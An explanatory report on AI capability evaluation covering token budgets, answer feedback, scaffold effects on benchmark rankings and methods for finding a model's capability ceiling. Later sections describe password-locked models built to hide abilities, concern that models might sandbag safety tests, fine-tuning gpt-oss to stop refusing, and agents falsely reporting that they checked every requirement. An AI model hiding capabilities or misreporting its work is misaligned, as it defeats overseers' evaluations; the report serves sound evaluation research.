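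The studies also measure budgets differently. Li and colleagues started a new run for each budget, while McFadyen and colleagues read the score at every budget from the same long runs. In its review of capability metrics, METR says an agent may work differently if it expects to have a day instead of a week, and recommends telling agents their budget and the scoring method. A model that knew it had only 1 million tokens might do better than AISI's curves suggest for that budget, in which case the true gain from a larger budget would be smaller. METR doesn't know how large this effect is.

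Diminishing returns also appear in AI research. METR (2026) had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. After more than $10,000 of spending, the agents had made progress that METR estimated would have cost between $0 and $3,000 with human researchers. The apparent improvements by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR measured them again, because the agents had kept the luckiest of many noisy results. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. METR's estimate of human costs is rough, and its scaffold probably wasted money on experiments, but METR doubts that a more efficient scaffold would have achieved a much larger speedup.

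### Whether feedback inflates scores

Telling a model that its answer is wrong can raise its score well above what a user would see, because someone with a real research question usually has nobody to tell them when an answer is right. On HLE, the reported gains imply that the models' first answers were right about 24% of the time. When models could submit more answers, about 33% of runs included a correct one without feedback, and about 50% did with feedback. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions so that a model couldn't try every option, but it could still use the feedback to rule out plausible answers one by one.

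The effect was smaller on other benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and HealthBench, feedback made no statistically significant difference to whether a model eventually succeeded.

Even the results without feedback can be too high, because a run counts as successful if any of its answers was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, and fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, models tended to keep a correct answer once they had found it.

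A second model might be able to choose the best of several answers. A small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues suggests that this recovers much of the lost score on some benchmarks. Li and colleagues had less success. Giving models four attempts instead of one raised the chance that at least one was correct by about half, but the models often failed to identify the correct attempt. GPT-5 was generally worse at judging the attempts than the models that had made them.

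Giving a model feedback during an evaluation is realistic when the task would also provide it in practice. A programmer can run tests, a proof checker can reject a faulty proof, and an attacker can see whether a stolen password works. For such tasks, an evaluation without feedback may underestimate what people can do with the model. Mistakes in medical or legal advice may not come to light for months, so the score for a single answer is a better guide to ordinary use in those fields.

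### Choosing a budget by cost per success

Irregular proposes choosing a budget by its *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. When few attempts succeed, the failed ones make up most of that total. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) found that the success rate affected the cost of a solved task more than the cost of a single run did. A solved task took 0.4 million output tokens in one test condition and 5.4 million in another.

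AISI and Irregular found that as the budget grows, cost per success first falls and then rises. It is high at very small budgets because most attempts end before they can succeed, and it rises at very large ones because money is spent on agents that have already made a fatal mistake. In an invented example, attempts at a small budget cost $1 each and succeed 5% of the time, so a success costs $20. At a medium budget, they cost $4 and succeed 25% of the time, or $16 per success. At a large budget, they cost $14 and succeed 40% of the time, or $35 per success.

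The medium budget is the best value, but it understates what the model can do. Moving to the large budget costs $10 more per attempt and adds 15 successes per 100 attempts, so each additional success costs about $67. A criminal who expects to steal thousands of dollars would pay that. In AISI's experiments, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at the best-value budget could miss such successes.

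An average over many tasks can also hide which ones the model solves. In AISI's illustration, 25 attempts at 2 million tokens use as many tokens as one attempt at 50 million. If each short attempt had an independent 5% chance of solving any given task, 25 short attempts would solve 72% of tasks, compared with 30% for one long attempt. But if short attempts always solved only the same 5% of tasks, 25 of them would still solve 5%. Testers can tell these cases apart by calculating the tokens used per success for each task. For finding the limit of a model's ability, AISI is developing a different rule that sets the minimum budget at the point where more compute no longer lets the model solve harder tasks.

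## How scaffolds change the score of a fixed model

The same model with the same budget can score very differently in two scaffolds. When researchers have run one model in two or more scaffolds, its scores have differed by anywhere from under 1 to nearly 48 percentage points. Some of the large differences come from a scaffold that suits the model badly, and at least one came from faulty grading. Differences between good scaffolds are usually smaller, but they can still change which of two models scores higher.

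### One turn of an agent

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, defines a scaffold as three procedures. C builds the text that the model reads, U carries out the action that the model proposes, and T decides when to stop. If the *state* is everything recorded so far, including the history, the files and the remaining budget, one turn looks like this:

context = C(state)

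action = model(context)

(result, new state) = U(state, action)

The turns repeat until T ends the run. The model does only the middle step, and a fault in any other step can lower its score.

In the earlier example of a bug in a forty-file program, the scaffold first writes a prompt with the task, the tools and any standing instructions. If the prompt leaves out something important, the model has to find it or guess. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, describes two scaffolds for an airline customer-service benchmark. One puts the airline's rules in the prompt, and the other leaves them in a file that the model has to open. A long list of tools can also hurt performance. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software company Vercel cut its agent's tools from 15 to 2 and its success rate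 rose from 80% to 100%.

The model then proposes an action, such as replacing a line in a file, and the scaffold has to parse it. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran five recent models in several scaffolds and traced many failures to this step. In OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, the model Kimi K3 often called the editing tool without specifying the text to insert. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical failures, and it stopped 48 of Kimi K3's runs for this mistake.

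Next, the scaffold carries out the action and returns the result. Li, Zhou and colleagues give an example in which Kimi made the same mistake in two scaffolds and recovered in only one. The task was to move some text in an image, and Kimi started the image editor GIMP in a way that left the program waiting for input forever. PI, a minimal scaffold with four tools, sets no time limit on commands, so Kimi received no further output and the run ended after 40 minutes with no image. In openJiuwen, the other scaffold, the command timed out after five minutes. Kimi worked out from the timeout message that its script lacked a command to quit GIMP, then found the finished image already on the disk and passed, partly by luck.

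Memory can fail if context compaction loses a fact the model needs later. This seems to have mattered little in Li, Zhou and colleagues' tests, where openJiuwen compressed Kimi's history in only one of 63 hard command-line tasks. In that case it replaced 1,450 messages with three and kept the important details.

The stopping rule can end a run too early or accept a false claim of success. Kimi failed 45 tasks in that set in openJiuwen, and 35 of those runs ended with a report saying that Kimi had checked every requirement. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) built a scaffold for small models that runs its own checks on the files and does not end the run if those checks fail. When they turned off five of its six checks, the average score fell by 0.152 on a 0-to-1 scale (95% confidence interval 0.064 to 0.246).

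*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a scaffold into six parts instead of three, but it also treats detecting and recovering from errors as one of the scaffold's main functions. The scaffold seldom makes the repair itself. In the paired runs that Li, Zhou and colleagues examined closely, the model itself initiated the response to an error 180 times out of 192. The scaffold mostly determined whether information about the error reached the model in time.

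### ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex

METR uses two scaffolds for most of its time-horizon measurements. In ReAct, the simpler one, the model takes an action, reads the result and takes another. In Triframe, an adviser first suggests a strategy, several copies of the model propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then runs the highest-rated action. This may catch a bad command before it runs, but it uses several model calls per action, so fewer actions fit into the same token budget.

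Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a simple loop like ReAct with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent, also has a simple main loop, but it can start extra agents to search the code or plan the next steps. Both products have much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Each company has tuned its product for its own models, while METR hasn't tuned ReAct or Triframe for any one family of models.

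### METR's 2024 experiment

In March 2024, METR reported how much about a year of scaffold development had improved its GPT-4 agents. It tested them on 195 tasks, including programming puzzles, server repairs and questions that required web searches. The simplest scaffold only let the model run commands. Later versions added tools for browsing, file editing and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight possible actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best.

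The raw version of GPT-4, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, completed 5% of the tasks in the simplest scaffold. The June 2023 version completed 30% in the same scaffold. METR's own improvements raised that to 38%, a gain that was not statistically significant. The 30% and 38% figures each have a margin of error of 6 points. If those errors were independent, the gain would be 8 points, give or take 8.5, so it could be zero or as large as 16 points.

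The rise from 5% to 30% came from OpenAI's training and not from a scaffold, though later papers cite this experiment as evidence that elicitation has large effects. The rise might have been smaller if METR had spent more than a day or two adapting its prompts to the raw model. For a model that its developer has already trained to use tools, the experiment shows a modest and uncertain gain.

A scaffold can also easily make a model perform worse. METR tried two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain toolkit, and both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model. METR expected further work to bring larger gains, partly because it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's API.

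### Claude Code and Codex against METR's defaults

If work on scaffolds raises a model's score, the effect should appear in products that large companies have spent years improving. Many readers of METR's reports suspected that its simple scaffolds made models look weaker than they are. In February 2026, METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct with the same model in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe with GPT-5 in Codex.

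Neither Claude Code nor Codex was clearly better than the scaffold METR compared it with. METR resampled its results many times and recalculated the time horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, which is almost a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe, but not significantly. Earlier tests with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max hadn't shown major improvements either.

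METR looked for ways the test might have been unfair to the products. It found that its scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and it rescored them. It also gave Claude Code 32 million tokens per task instead of 8 million, and the time horizon barely changed. METR didn't test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained for the Codex scaffold. It doubted that this model would more than double the time horizon, though a doubling would still be a large gap.

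The transcripts suggest that the products were working outside their normal use. GPT-5 in Codex often stopped and offered to do more if the user wanted, but there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once wrote a four-step plan, discovered at the fourth step that the result was poor, and submitted it anyway. People usually supervise these products and would have told the agent to continue, so METR's result applies to agents working alone. The time horizons are also too uncertain to rule out moderate differences.

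The comparison also measured each product against the better of METR's two scaffolds for that model. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe.

### Large and small differences on other benchmarks

The largest differences come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. HAL ran several models on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a small set of real software bugs, in two scaffolds: SWE-Agent, designed for repairing code, and HAL's own Generalist, which handles many kinds of tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who collected the results, report gaps between the scaffolds of 34 points for two models and nearly 48 for a third.

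Three other studies found both large and small score differences between scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Starace published his hypotheses in advance. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 67 office tasks in ten languages, using four scaffolds. *Finding the Right Fit* includes Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks.

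Two studies of programming tasks found only small differences between scaffolds. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three scaffolds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks that involved repairing or extending real software.

| Study | Model | Best scaffold | Worst scaffold | Difference (points) |
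|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAL, SWE-bench Verified Mini | o4-mini | SWE-Agent | Generalist | nearly 48 |
| HAL, SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-Agent, 68% | Generalist, 34% | 34 |
| HAL, SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5 | SWE-Agent, 46% | Generalist, 12% | 34 |
| Starace, GAIA Level 2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Planner-Actor-Rater, 84% | ReAct, 56% | 28 |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 4 | Claude Opus 5 | OpenHands, 57% | PI, 30% | 27 |
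| PolyWorkBench | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code, 92.3% | Codex, 69.8% | 22.5 |
| Vats and Golev | MiniMax M2.5 | OpenCode and OpenHands, 46% | Goose, 38% | 8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Inkling | OpenCode, 91.6% | PI, 84.1% | 7.5 |
| Vats and Golev | Qwen 3.6 Plus | OpenCode and OpenHands, 50% | Goose, 48% | 2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Kimi K3 | OpenCode, 97.7% | PI, 96.0% | 1.7 |
| PolyWorkBench | GLM-5.1 | Hermes, 79.0% | Codex, 78.1% | 0.9 |
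| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | GLM-5.3 | PI, 96.6% | mini-swe-agent, 95.6% | 0.9 |

These differences are the best scaffold's score minus the worst's, while an elicitation gap is the best score minus the one the tester got. A tester who picks a sensible scaffold usually misses much less than the full range. On Terminal-Bench 4, a tester who ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code would have missed 8 points of the 27-point range, and one who ran GPT-6 Astra in Codex would have missed 5 points. On the other two benchmarks in *Finding the Right Fit*, Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude, and Codex was within 3 points of the best for GPT. METR's null result also comes from comparing good scaffolds, so it doesn't contradict the large differences in the table.

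### Broken and mismatched scaffolds

A scaffold can score badly because of a flaw in the benchmark's grading. On TAU-bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent changes bookings for a simulated customer, HAL's Generalist scaffold scored 13 points lower than one written for the benchmark. Liu traced the difference to the grading. TAU-bench grades a conversation only if it formally ends, either because the agent hands the customer over to a person or because the simulated customer signs off. The Generalist often sent a closing message and exited before either happened. HAL had therefore graded only 51% of the Generalist's conversations, compared with 98% of the other scaffold's, and counted the rest as failures.

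When Liu graded the missing conversations under the benchmark's own rules, the Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43% and the two scaffolds tied. Most of that gain came from tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing, because they pass as long as the database is unchanged. But the Generalist's success rate also rose from 28% to 33% on tasks that require changing the database. HAL's maintainers reproduced the error and added a warning to the leaderboard in October 2026.

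This error can't explain the gaps of 34 to 48 points, which come from a different benchmark. Those gaps are also too large to be chance, even with only 50 tasks. But they involve the same Generalist scaffold, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that scaffolds can fail silently and make models look worse. GPT-5 solved nearly four times as many tasks in SWE-Agent as in the Generalist, so the Generalist's 12% more likely reflects a poor match or a fault than the usual drop in score from using a general-purpose scaffold.

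A scaffold that works correctly can also suit one model and not another. The evidence is mixed on whether models do best in their own company's product. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better in Claude Code than in Codex on PolyWorkBench, and *Harness-Bench* (2026) cites a similar finding from another benchmark, AgencyBench. But GPT-5.5 scored higher in Hermes than in Codex on PolyWorkBench, and in *Finding the Right Fit* GPT-6 Astra never got its best score in Codex. A model's behavior may matter more than which company made it. For example, GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its commands in PI, so PI's lack of a default limit hurt it less than it hurt Kimi.

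### Benchmark difficulty and model strength

The differences on SWE-Bench Pro V2 are small partly because of a ceiling effect. If a model already solves 96% of the tasks, a better scaffold can add at most 4 percentage points. The same improvement adds more points in the middle of the scale. Under a logistic curve like the one METR uses for time horizons, a change that raises one model's score from 50% to 73% would raise another's from 95% to only 98%.

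Scores near the maximum on the full benchmark hide some of the differences between scaffolds. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 32 in OpenCode and 21 in PI, a difference of 22 percentage points, compared with 7.5 on the full set. Kimi K3's range across scaffolds grew from 1.7 points to 8. GLM-5.3 still solved 43 or 44 of these tasks in every scaffold, so the choice of scaffold seems to make little difference for some models. GLM-5.1's score also varied little between scaffolds on PolyWorkBench, where it was far from the maximum.

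Partial credit might also reduce the differences between scaffolds. Terminal-Bench 4 grades each task as pass or fail, and Claude Opus 5's scores on it spanned 27 points. Its scores spanned 11 points on the same study's two other benchmarks, which give credit for incomplete work. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule.

Scaffolds can help very small models enormously, and stronger models seem likely to need less help. Wang and Huang tested a two-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop. It scored 0.821 in the Mingbird scaffold and 0.271 in the best of three others. In those three, the model failed mainly by giving up or never starting, rather than by getting answers wrong. Of its 54 runs in them, 31 scored zero and 53 stopped within two minutes, although the limit was at least an hour and a half. Wang and Huang designed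 both Mingbird and the tasks, which probably favours their scaffold, but they tested the completion checks on tasks that were not used in the design.

Starace predicted that the best models would depend least on the scaffold. On GAIA's easier questions, the gap between scaffolds did shrink, from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model gained the most. This is probably because Opus could already answer most of the easy questions in any scaffold, while the hard ones left it room to improve and it was capable enough to use the extra structure. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved at most six of the 63 tasks on Terminal-Bench 4, and no scaffold made much difference to it. The effect of a scaffold therefore seems to depend on how hard the tasks are for the model, and a stronger model can be just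 as sensitive as a weaker one if its tasks are harder.

### Budgets and chance

Scaffolds given the same time limit can use very different numbers of tokens. Vats and Golev allowed every run 15 minutes. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved about half of the tasks in both Goose and OpenCode, but OpenCode used about 1.1 million tokens per solved task, roughly 40 times Goose's 28,000. Some of this gap may come from how the scaffolds count tokens. Goose's figures work out at fewer than 800 tokens per turn, which is hard to explain if it sends the model its instructions and history every turn. OpenHands, which reports tokens the same way as OpenCode, used only about a quarter fewer than OpenCode per solved task with the same model.

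Higher spending doesn't reliably produce higher scores. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of tasks in PI at $4.66 per task and 52% in DeepSeek's scaffold at $19.94. Unequal budgets therefore can't explain most of the differences in the table, although they may explain a few. For example, a time limit can lower the score of a scaffold that wastes minutes on a stuck command, even if it uses few tokens.

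Unequal tools are a more serious problem in Starace's comparison. His ReAct scaffold had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. The 28-point gap for Opus is between ReAct and one of the others, so it reflects differences in both tools and structure. A technical fault also ended many of Opus's runs in the other two scaffolds. The gap is 28 points if those runs are excluded, but 14 if they count as failures. Starace prefers the larger figure because the scaffold didn't cause the fault. But excluding the runs would exaggerate the gap if the fault was more common on hard questions.

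Small samples add to the disagreement. Vats and Golev used 50 tasks, so their largest difference, 8 points, equals four tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 18 points. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the scaffold moved one model's score on TAU-bench by up to 27 points. They used only 15 tasks, so that difference also equals four tasks, and they treat it as an estimate without statistical significance.

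Chance also inflates these differences, because the best score minus the worst can't be negative. If three scaffolds were equally good, one would still come first and another last. The more scaffolds a study compares, the larger this accidental gap becomes. PolyWorkBench complicates the comparison further by reporting the best of three runs for each pairing of model and scaffold. When it instead took the best of three attempts at each task, Claude Opus 4.8's range fell from 22.5 points to 14, which suggests that some of the model's trouble in Codex was inconsistency.

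### How a scaffold can reverse a ranking

A scaffold that helped every model equally would change scores but not rankings. The scaffolds in *Finding the Right Fit* did not. Li, Zhou and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on the same 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 solved | 31 solved | Claude, by 8 points |
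| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | GPT, by 13 points |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | GPT, by 17 points |
| PI | 19 | 38 | GPT, by 30 points |
| Each company's own product | 31 (Claude Code) | 35 (Codex) | GPT, by 6 points |

A leaderboard that used OpenHands would put Claude first by five tasks, and one that used PI would put GPT first by 19. Each model attempted each task only once, so Claude's lead could be luck, but GPT's is almost certainly too large for that. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT's advantage depends on the scaffold, and weaker evidence that Claude is better in OpenHands.

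The same caution applies to Zhang, Xu and colleagues' more general claim that, when leading models are close in ability, the scaffold often affects the score on long tasks more than the model does. In their experiment, each of three models attempted 100 programming tasks twice in each of three scaffolds. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved it by only 2.5 to 5. They counted six ranking reversals in nine comparisons, but three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, or one solved attempt out of 200.

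The experiment's design also favours their conclusion, because they chose models that were close together on a public leaderboard and scaffolds that ranged from a deliberately bare loop to one with retries, self-checks and error recovery. Dan and colleagues chose models that were further apart and scaffolds that people commonly use, and found the opposite. The model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, and the scaffold explained 0.3%. Most of the rest came from the tasks and chance. Each study's ratio depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers picked, so neither is a general fact about AI systems.

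### One common scaffold or the best for each model

Testing models in a common scaffold, with the same tools, prompt and stopping rule, ensures that no model leads because of its company's extra work on the scaffold. On SWE-bench Pro, the six leading models scored within 5 points of each other in one standard scaffold, according to Zhang, Xu and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in that scaffold. If a leaderboard let only some companies use their own products, a model could therefore rank higher because of its scaffold. Epoch AI recommends mini-swe-agent, a very simple scaffold, for comparisons between models.

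A shared scaffold can still favor some models over others. PI, for example, works far better with GPT than with Claude. A shared scaffold can also do so much of the task that it hides differences between models. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues studied a benchmark in which agents had to collect trade records from an unreliable database. Its standard scaffold repeated failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results itself. Under this scaffold, seven models submitted identical data on the task the researchers examined, and on the published leaderboard a script with no language model scored within a point of the best. When the models had to do all of this work themselves, their average accuracy over five tasks ranged from 0 to 97%.

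Using each model's best scaffold avoids penalising a model for a scaffold that suits it poorly, and it matches the definition of the elicitation gap. It also shows what a well-informed buyer could get, since people use a model and a scaffold together. But which scaffold counts as "best" depends on how hard someone looked. A company may spend months tuning a scaffold for its own model, while an outside tester tries two for a rival's. If a tester tries ten scaffolds and reports the highest score, that score will also be partly due to luck, unless a second set of tasks confirms the choice.

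The two approaches can rank models differently even when the data are good. On PolyWorkBench, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% with its best scaffold and GLM-5.2 scored 88.7% with its own. But GLM-5.2 averaged 85% across the four scaffolds and Claude averaged 80%, because GLM-5.2 did well in all of them. Claude is the better choice for such tasks if you can choose the scaffold, but GLM-5.2 might be better if you have to fit a model into an existing system.

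For safety evaluators, the best-scaffold score is the right one, and a common scaffold gives only a lower bound. For comparing models, a grid of several models in several scaffolds is more informative than either approach, because it shows whether one model's lead holds when the scaffold changes. Even HAL hasn't run every combination of the 54 models and 13 scaffolds that *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) counts in its data, so researchers can only partly separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold.

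The main objection to a full grid is its cost. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on their first 21,730 runs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues consider two models in two scaffolds the smallest useful design, which takes four sets of runs instead of two. Starace suggests that testing a model in even one alternative scaffold would reveal whether its score is fragile. In the Terminal-Bench 4 comparison, adding PI to a test in OpenHands would have been enough to show that Claude's lead depended on the scaffold.

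## How evaluators look for a model's upper limit

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what users could get it to do, including users who try harder than the company's own testers did. Evaluators therefore look for a ceiling, a level of capability that the model is unlikely to exceed, whoever uses it. No test can prove that they have found it. They can push the model as far as time and access allow, check their methods on models whose true ability they know, and add a safety margin for whatever they missed. Fine-tuning has worked best in such checks, but many outside evaluators can't use it on the strongest models.

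### Why safety decisions need a ceiling

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, its researchers gave the model long written questions about how someone might create a biological threat. The version prepared for release scored about zero because it refused to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version the team had trained to stop refusing and to do better at biology beat human experts, who score roughly 20%. Anyone who downloads the model can attempt similar training, and OpenAI can't take the weights back.

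The zero and the expert-level score are both correct, but they measure different things. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should publish results from both before and after adding safeguards, because either alone can mislead. They found that companies rarely tested both versions of a model.

A ceiling also depends on who is doing the pushing. Let C(R) be all the configurations, including fine-tuned versions, that someone with resources R could build. The ceiling for that person is

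ceiling(R) = the highest S(m, c) for any c in C(R).

More resources can only add configurations, so the ceiling never falls as R grows. According to AISI, the resources that matter are skill in elicitation, enough subject expertise to write good prompts and judge the answers, and computing power. Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary who had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train a comparable model from scratch. If they had assumed an adversary with fewer resources, they could have reported a lower ceiling for the same model.

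Testing just before release may also be too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that a company's internal use of a powerful model can already endanger the public, and recommends earlier testing and better forecasts of capability.

### From a baseline to a held-out score

METR's guidelines and AISI's protocol describe much the same procedure. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has since added more specific advice. The network consists of government bodies from ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU.

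Evaluators first run the model in a sensible basic setup to get a baseline for measuring later gains. METR's minimum is a scaffold that lets the model reason in writing, use a command line and manage tasks too long for its context window. METR also wants at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools. If the new model handles its tools worse than an older one, the setup is probably at fault. The International Network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores, since a large shortfall may mean the host is running a degraded version of the model.

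Evaluators next pilot the model on a few tasks, perhaps two to five, and read the transcripts. Many of the failures have little to do with ability. The model may write that it can't use the internet, wait for approval from a user who doesn't exist, or do half the task and suggest that somebody else finish it. METR classes such failures as "spurious" if an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject could spot and correct them, and if they keep recurring in the same direction.

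The evaluator then tries to improve the model's performance on development tasks, changing prompts, tools and settings and recording each change. The final score must come from separate tasks, because the prompt or scaffold that does best in development may have done so partly by luck. The International Network calls reusing the same tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final score, though it says the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. Holding out a quarter of a 100-task benchmark leaves only 25 tasks for the final score. If the model solves about half of them, the 95% margin of error is roughly plus or minus 20 percentage points, which is larger than many measured elicitation gaps.

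METR uses the term "trade-offs" for failures that are neither spurious nor clear limits of ability. For example, an agent might check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to hurry would fix this task and hurt its performance on others. METR lets the evaluator either correct such failures wherever they appear or fix them on the development tasks and accept whatever remains in the final test. The evaluator can stop tuning after dealing with all the major kinds of failure, or with the five most important if new kinds keep appearing.

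If a spurious failure occurs during the final run on held-out tasks, the evaluator can fix the problem and rerun the task, continue from the point of failure, or count the run as a success. The last option can push the score above what the model would achieve, which is tolerable when looking for an upper limit but would be a serious error in a study of ordinary use. METR also says that evaluators shouldn't choose which runs to exclude or repeat in a way that lowers the total score, because a developer who wanted a low score could abuse that discretion.

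At the end, the evaluators explain every run that fell short of full marks and state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. They don't have to rule out that another team would find one within a week by trying a hundred strategies. Ideally, METR would have a second team look for one, which would test the statement directly. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines.

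### What each method adds and what access it needs

The methods differ in how deeply they reach into the model, and the deeper ones need more access.

| Method | What it does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Clarifies the task or asks the model to plan and check its work | Chatbot or API |
| Example answers | Show the model the format and quality of answer the tester wants | Chatbot or API |
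| Prefilling | Supplies the first words of the model's own answer, which it then continues | An API that allows it, or the weights |
| Fine-tuning | Changes the model's habits, including refusals, and can teach it new skills | A fine-tuning service, or the weights |
| Activation steering | Alters the numbers inside the network while it runs, to push it towards a kind of behaviour | The weights |

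Prompts and examples don't change a model's weights, so they work only if the model already responds to them. If training has given the model a strong tendency to refuse or give up, a better-worded request may not overcome it, but fine-tuning can remove it. Fine-tuning takes more data, money and expertise than prompting, and a model tuned on a narrow set of tasks may get worse at others.

### Models with a known hidden ability

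Nobody can tell how much of an ordinary model's ability an elicitation method has missed. Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Elicitation Game* by building models and hiding abilities in them. They were concerned that developers, or the models themselves, might have a reason to want a poor result on a safety test.

They trained *password-locked* models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a certain password. The score with the password shows what the model can do. The researchers then withheld the password and tried to recover the ability by other means. A natural way to express success is the share of the hidden ability that a method recovers:

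r = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score).

If a model scored 30% when locked, 60% with the password and 54% after some elicitation, r would be 24/30, or 0.8. (These numbers are invented.)

The team also made a tougher kind of locked model using *circuit-breaking*, a training technique that disrupts how a model internally processes the chosen material. They tested both kinds on programming problems and on multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction.

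On the multiple-choice questions, example answers and prefilling recovered the hidden ability fairly well, and combining methods helped. This was true even for the circuit-broken models, though they were harder to unlock. The hidden ability was much harder to recover on the programming tasks. For the circuit-broken models, the only methods that worked on these tasks were fine-tuning on the task and training the model not to refuse. Activation steering was ineffective. The researchers concluded that evaluators should fine-tune if they can.

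One likely reason for the difference is answer length. A multiple-choice question takes one correct letter, while a working program takes many correct steps in a row, so a model whose ability is only partly elicited by the prompt may still score zero on the programming task.

### Whether hidden ability resembles unelicited ability

A password-locked model has a complete skill that it uses whenever it sees the password, so researchers know the skill is there. An ordinary model's unelicited ability may have no such trigger. It might need a better plan, a tool that nobody has built or ten times the token budget. A little fine-tuning supplies none of these, so success on locked models may make fine-tuning look more powerful than it is on ordinary ones. Tests on circuit-broken models may make prompting look weaker than it is on ordinary ones, because most models haven't been trained to resist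 elicitation.

However, some ordinary failures resemble a lock. A model that could answer completely may refuse, or may wrongly act as if it had no internet access. The gpt-oss experiment included both failures, and fine-tuning affected them very differently.

Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its general ability. For biology, they then trained it with a web browser on expert questions and on laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. Its scores rose substantially on many biology tests, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

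For cybersecurity, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. Its score on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error. On simulated networks, neither it nor any other model in the comparison completed an attack without hints. The model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals for training to remove. It failed because it misjudged time limits, used its tools badly and abandoned promising approaches too soon. Web access hardly helped. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Other methods, such as imitating a stronger model's successful runs or choosing the best of several proposed actions, added no more than four percentage points.

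The results suggest that experiments with locked models are a reasonable guide to refusals and bad habits but a poor guide to weaknesses in long tasks. They don't prove that gpt-oss had reached its limit in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training set was small, their scaffolds were simple, and other researchers had gained more from scaffolds that delegate work to several agents.

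Whether fine-tuning revealed an existing ability or taught a new one matters little for a safety decision. If the assumed adversary could do the same training, the result counts toward the most that adversary could get from the model. The distinction matters more when evaluators are deciding whether the original test was badly run.

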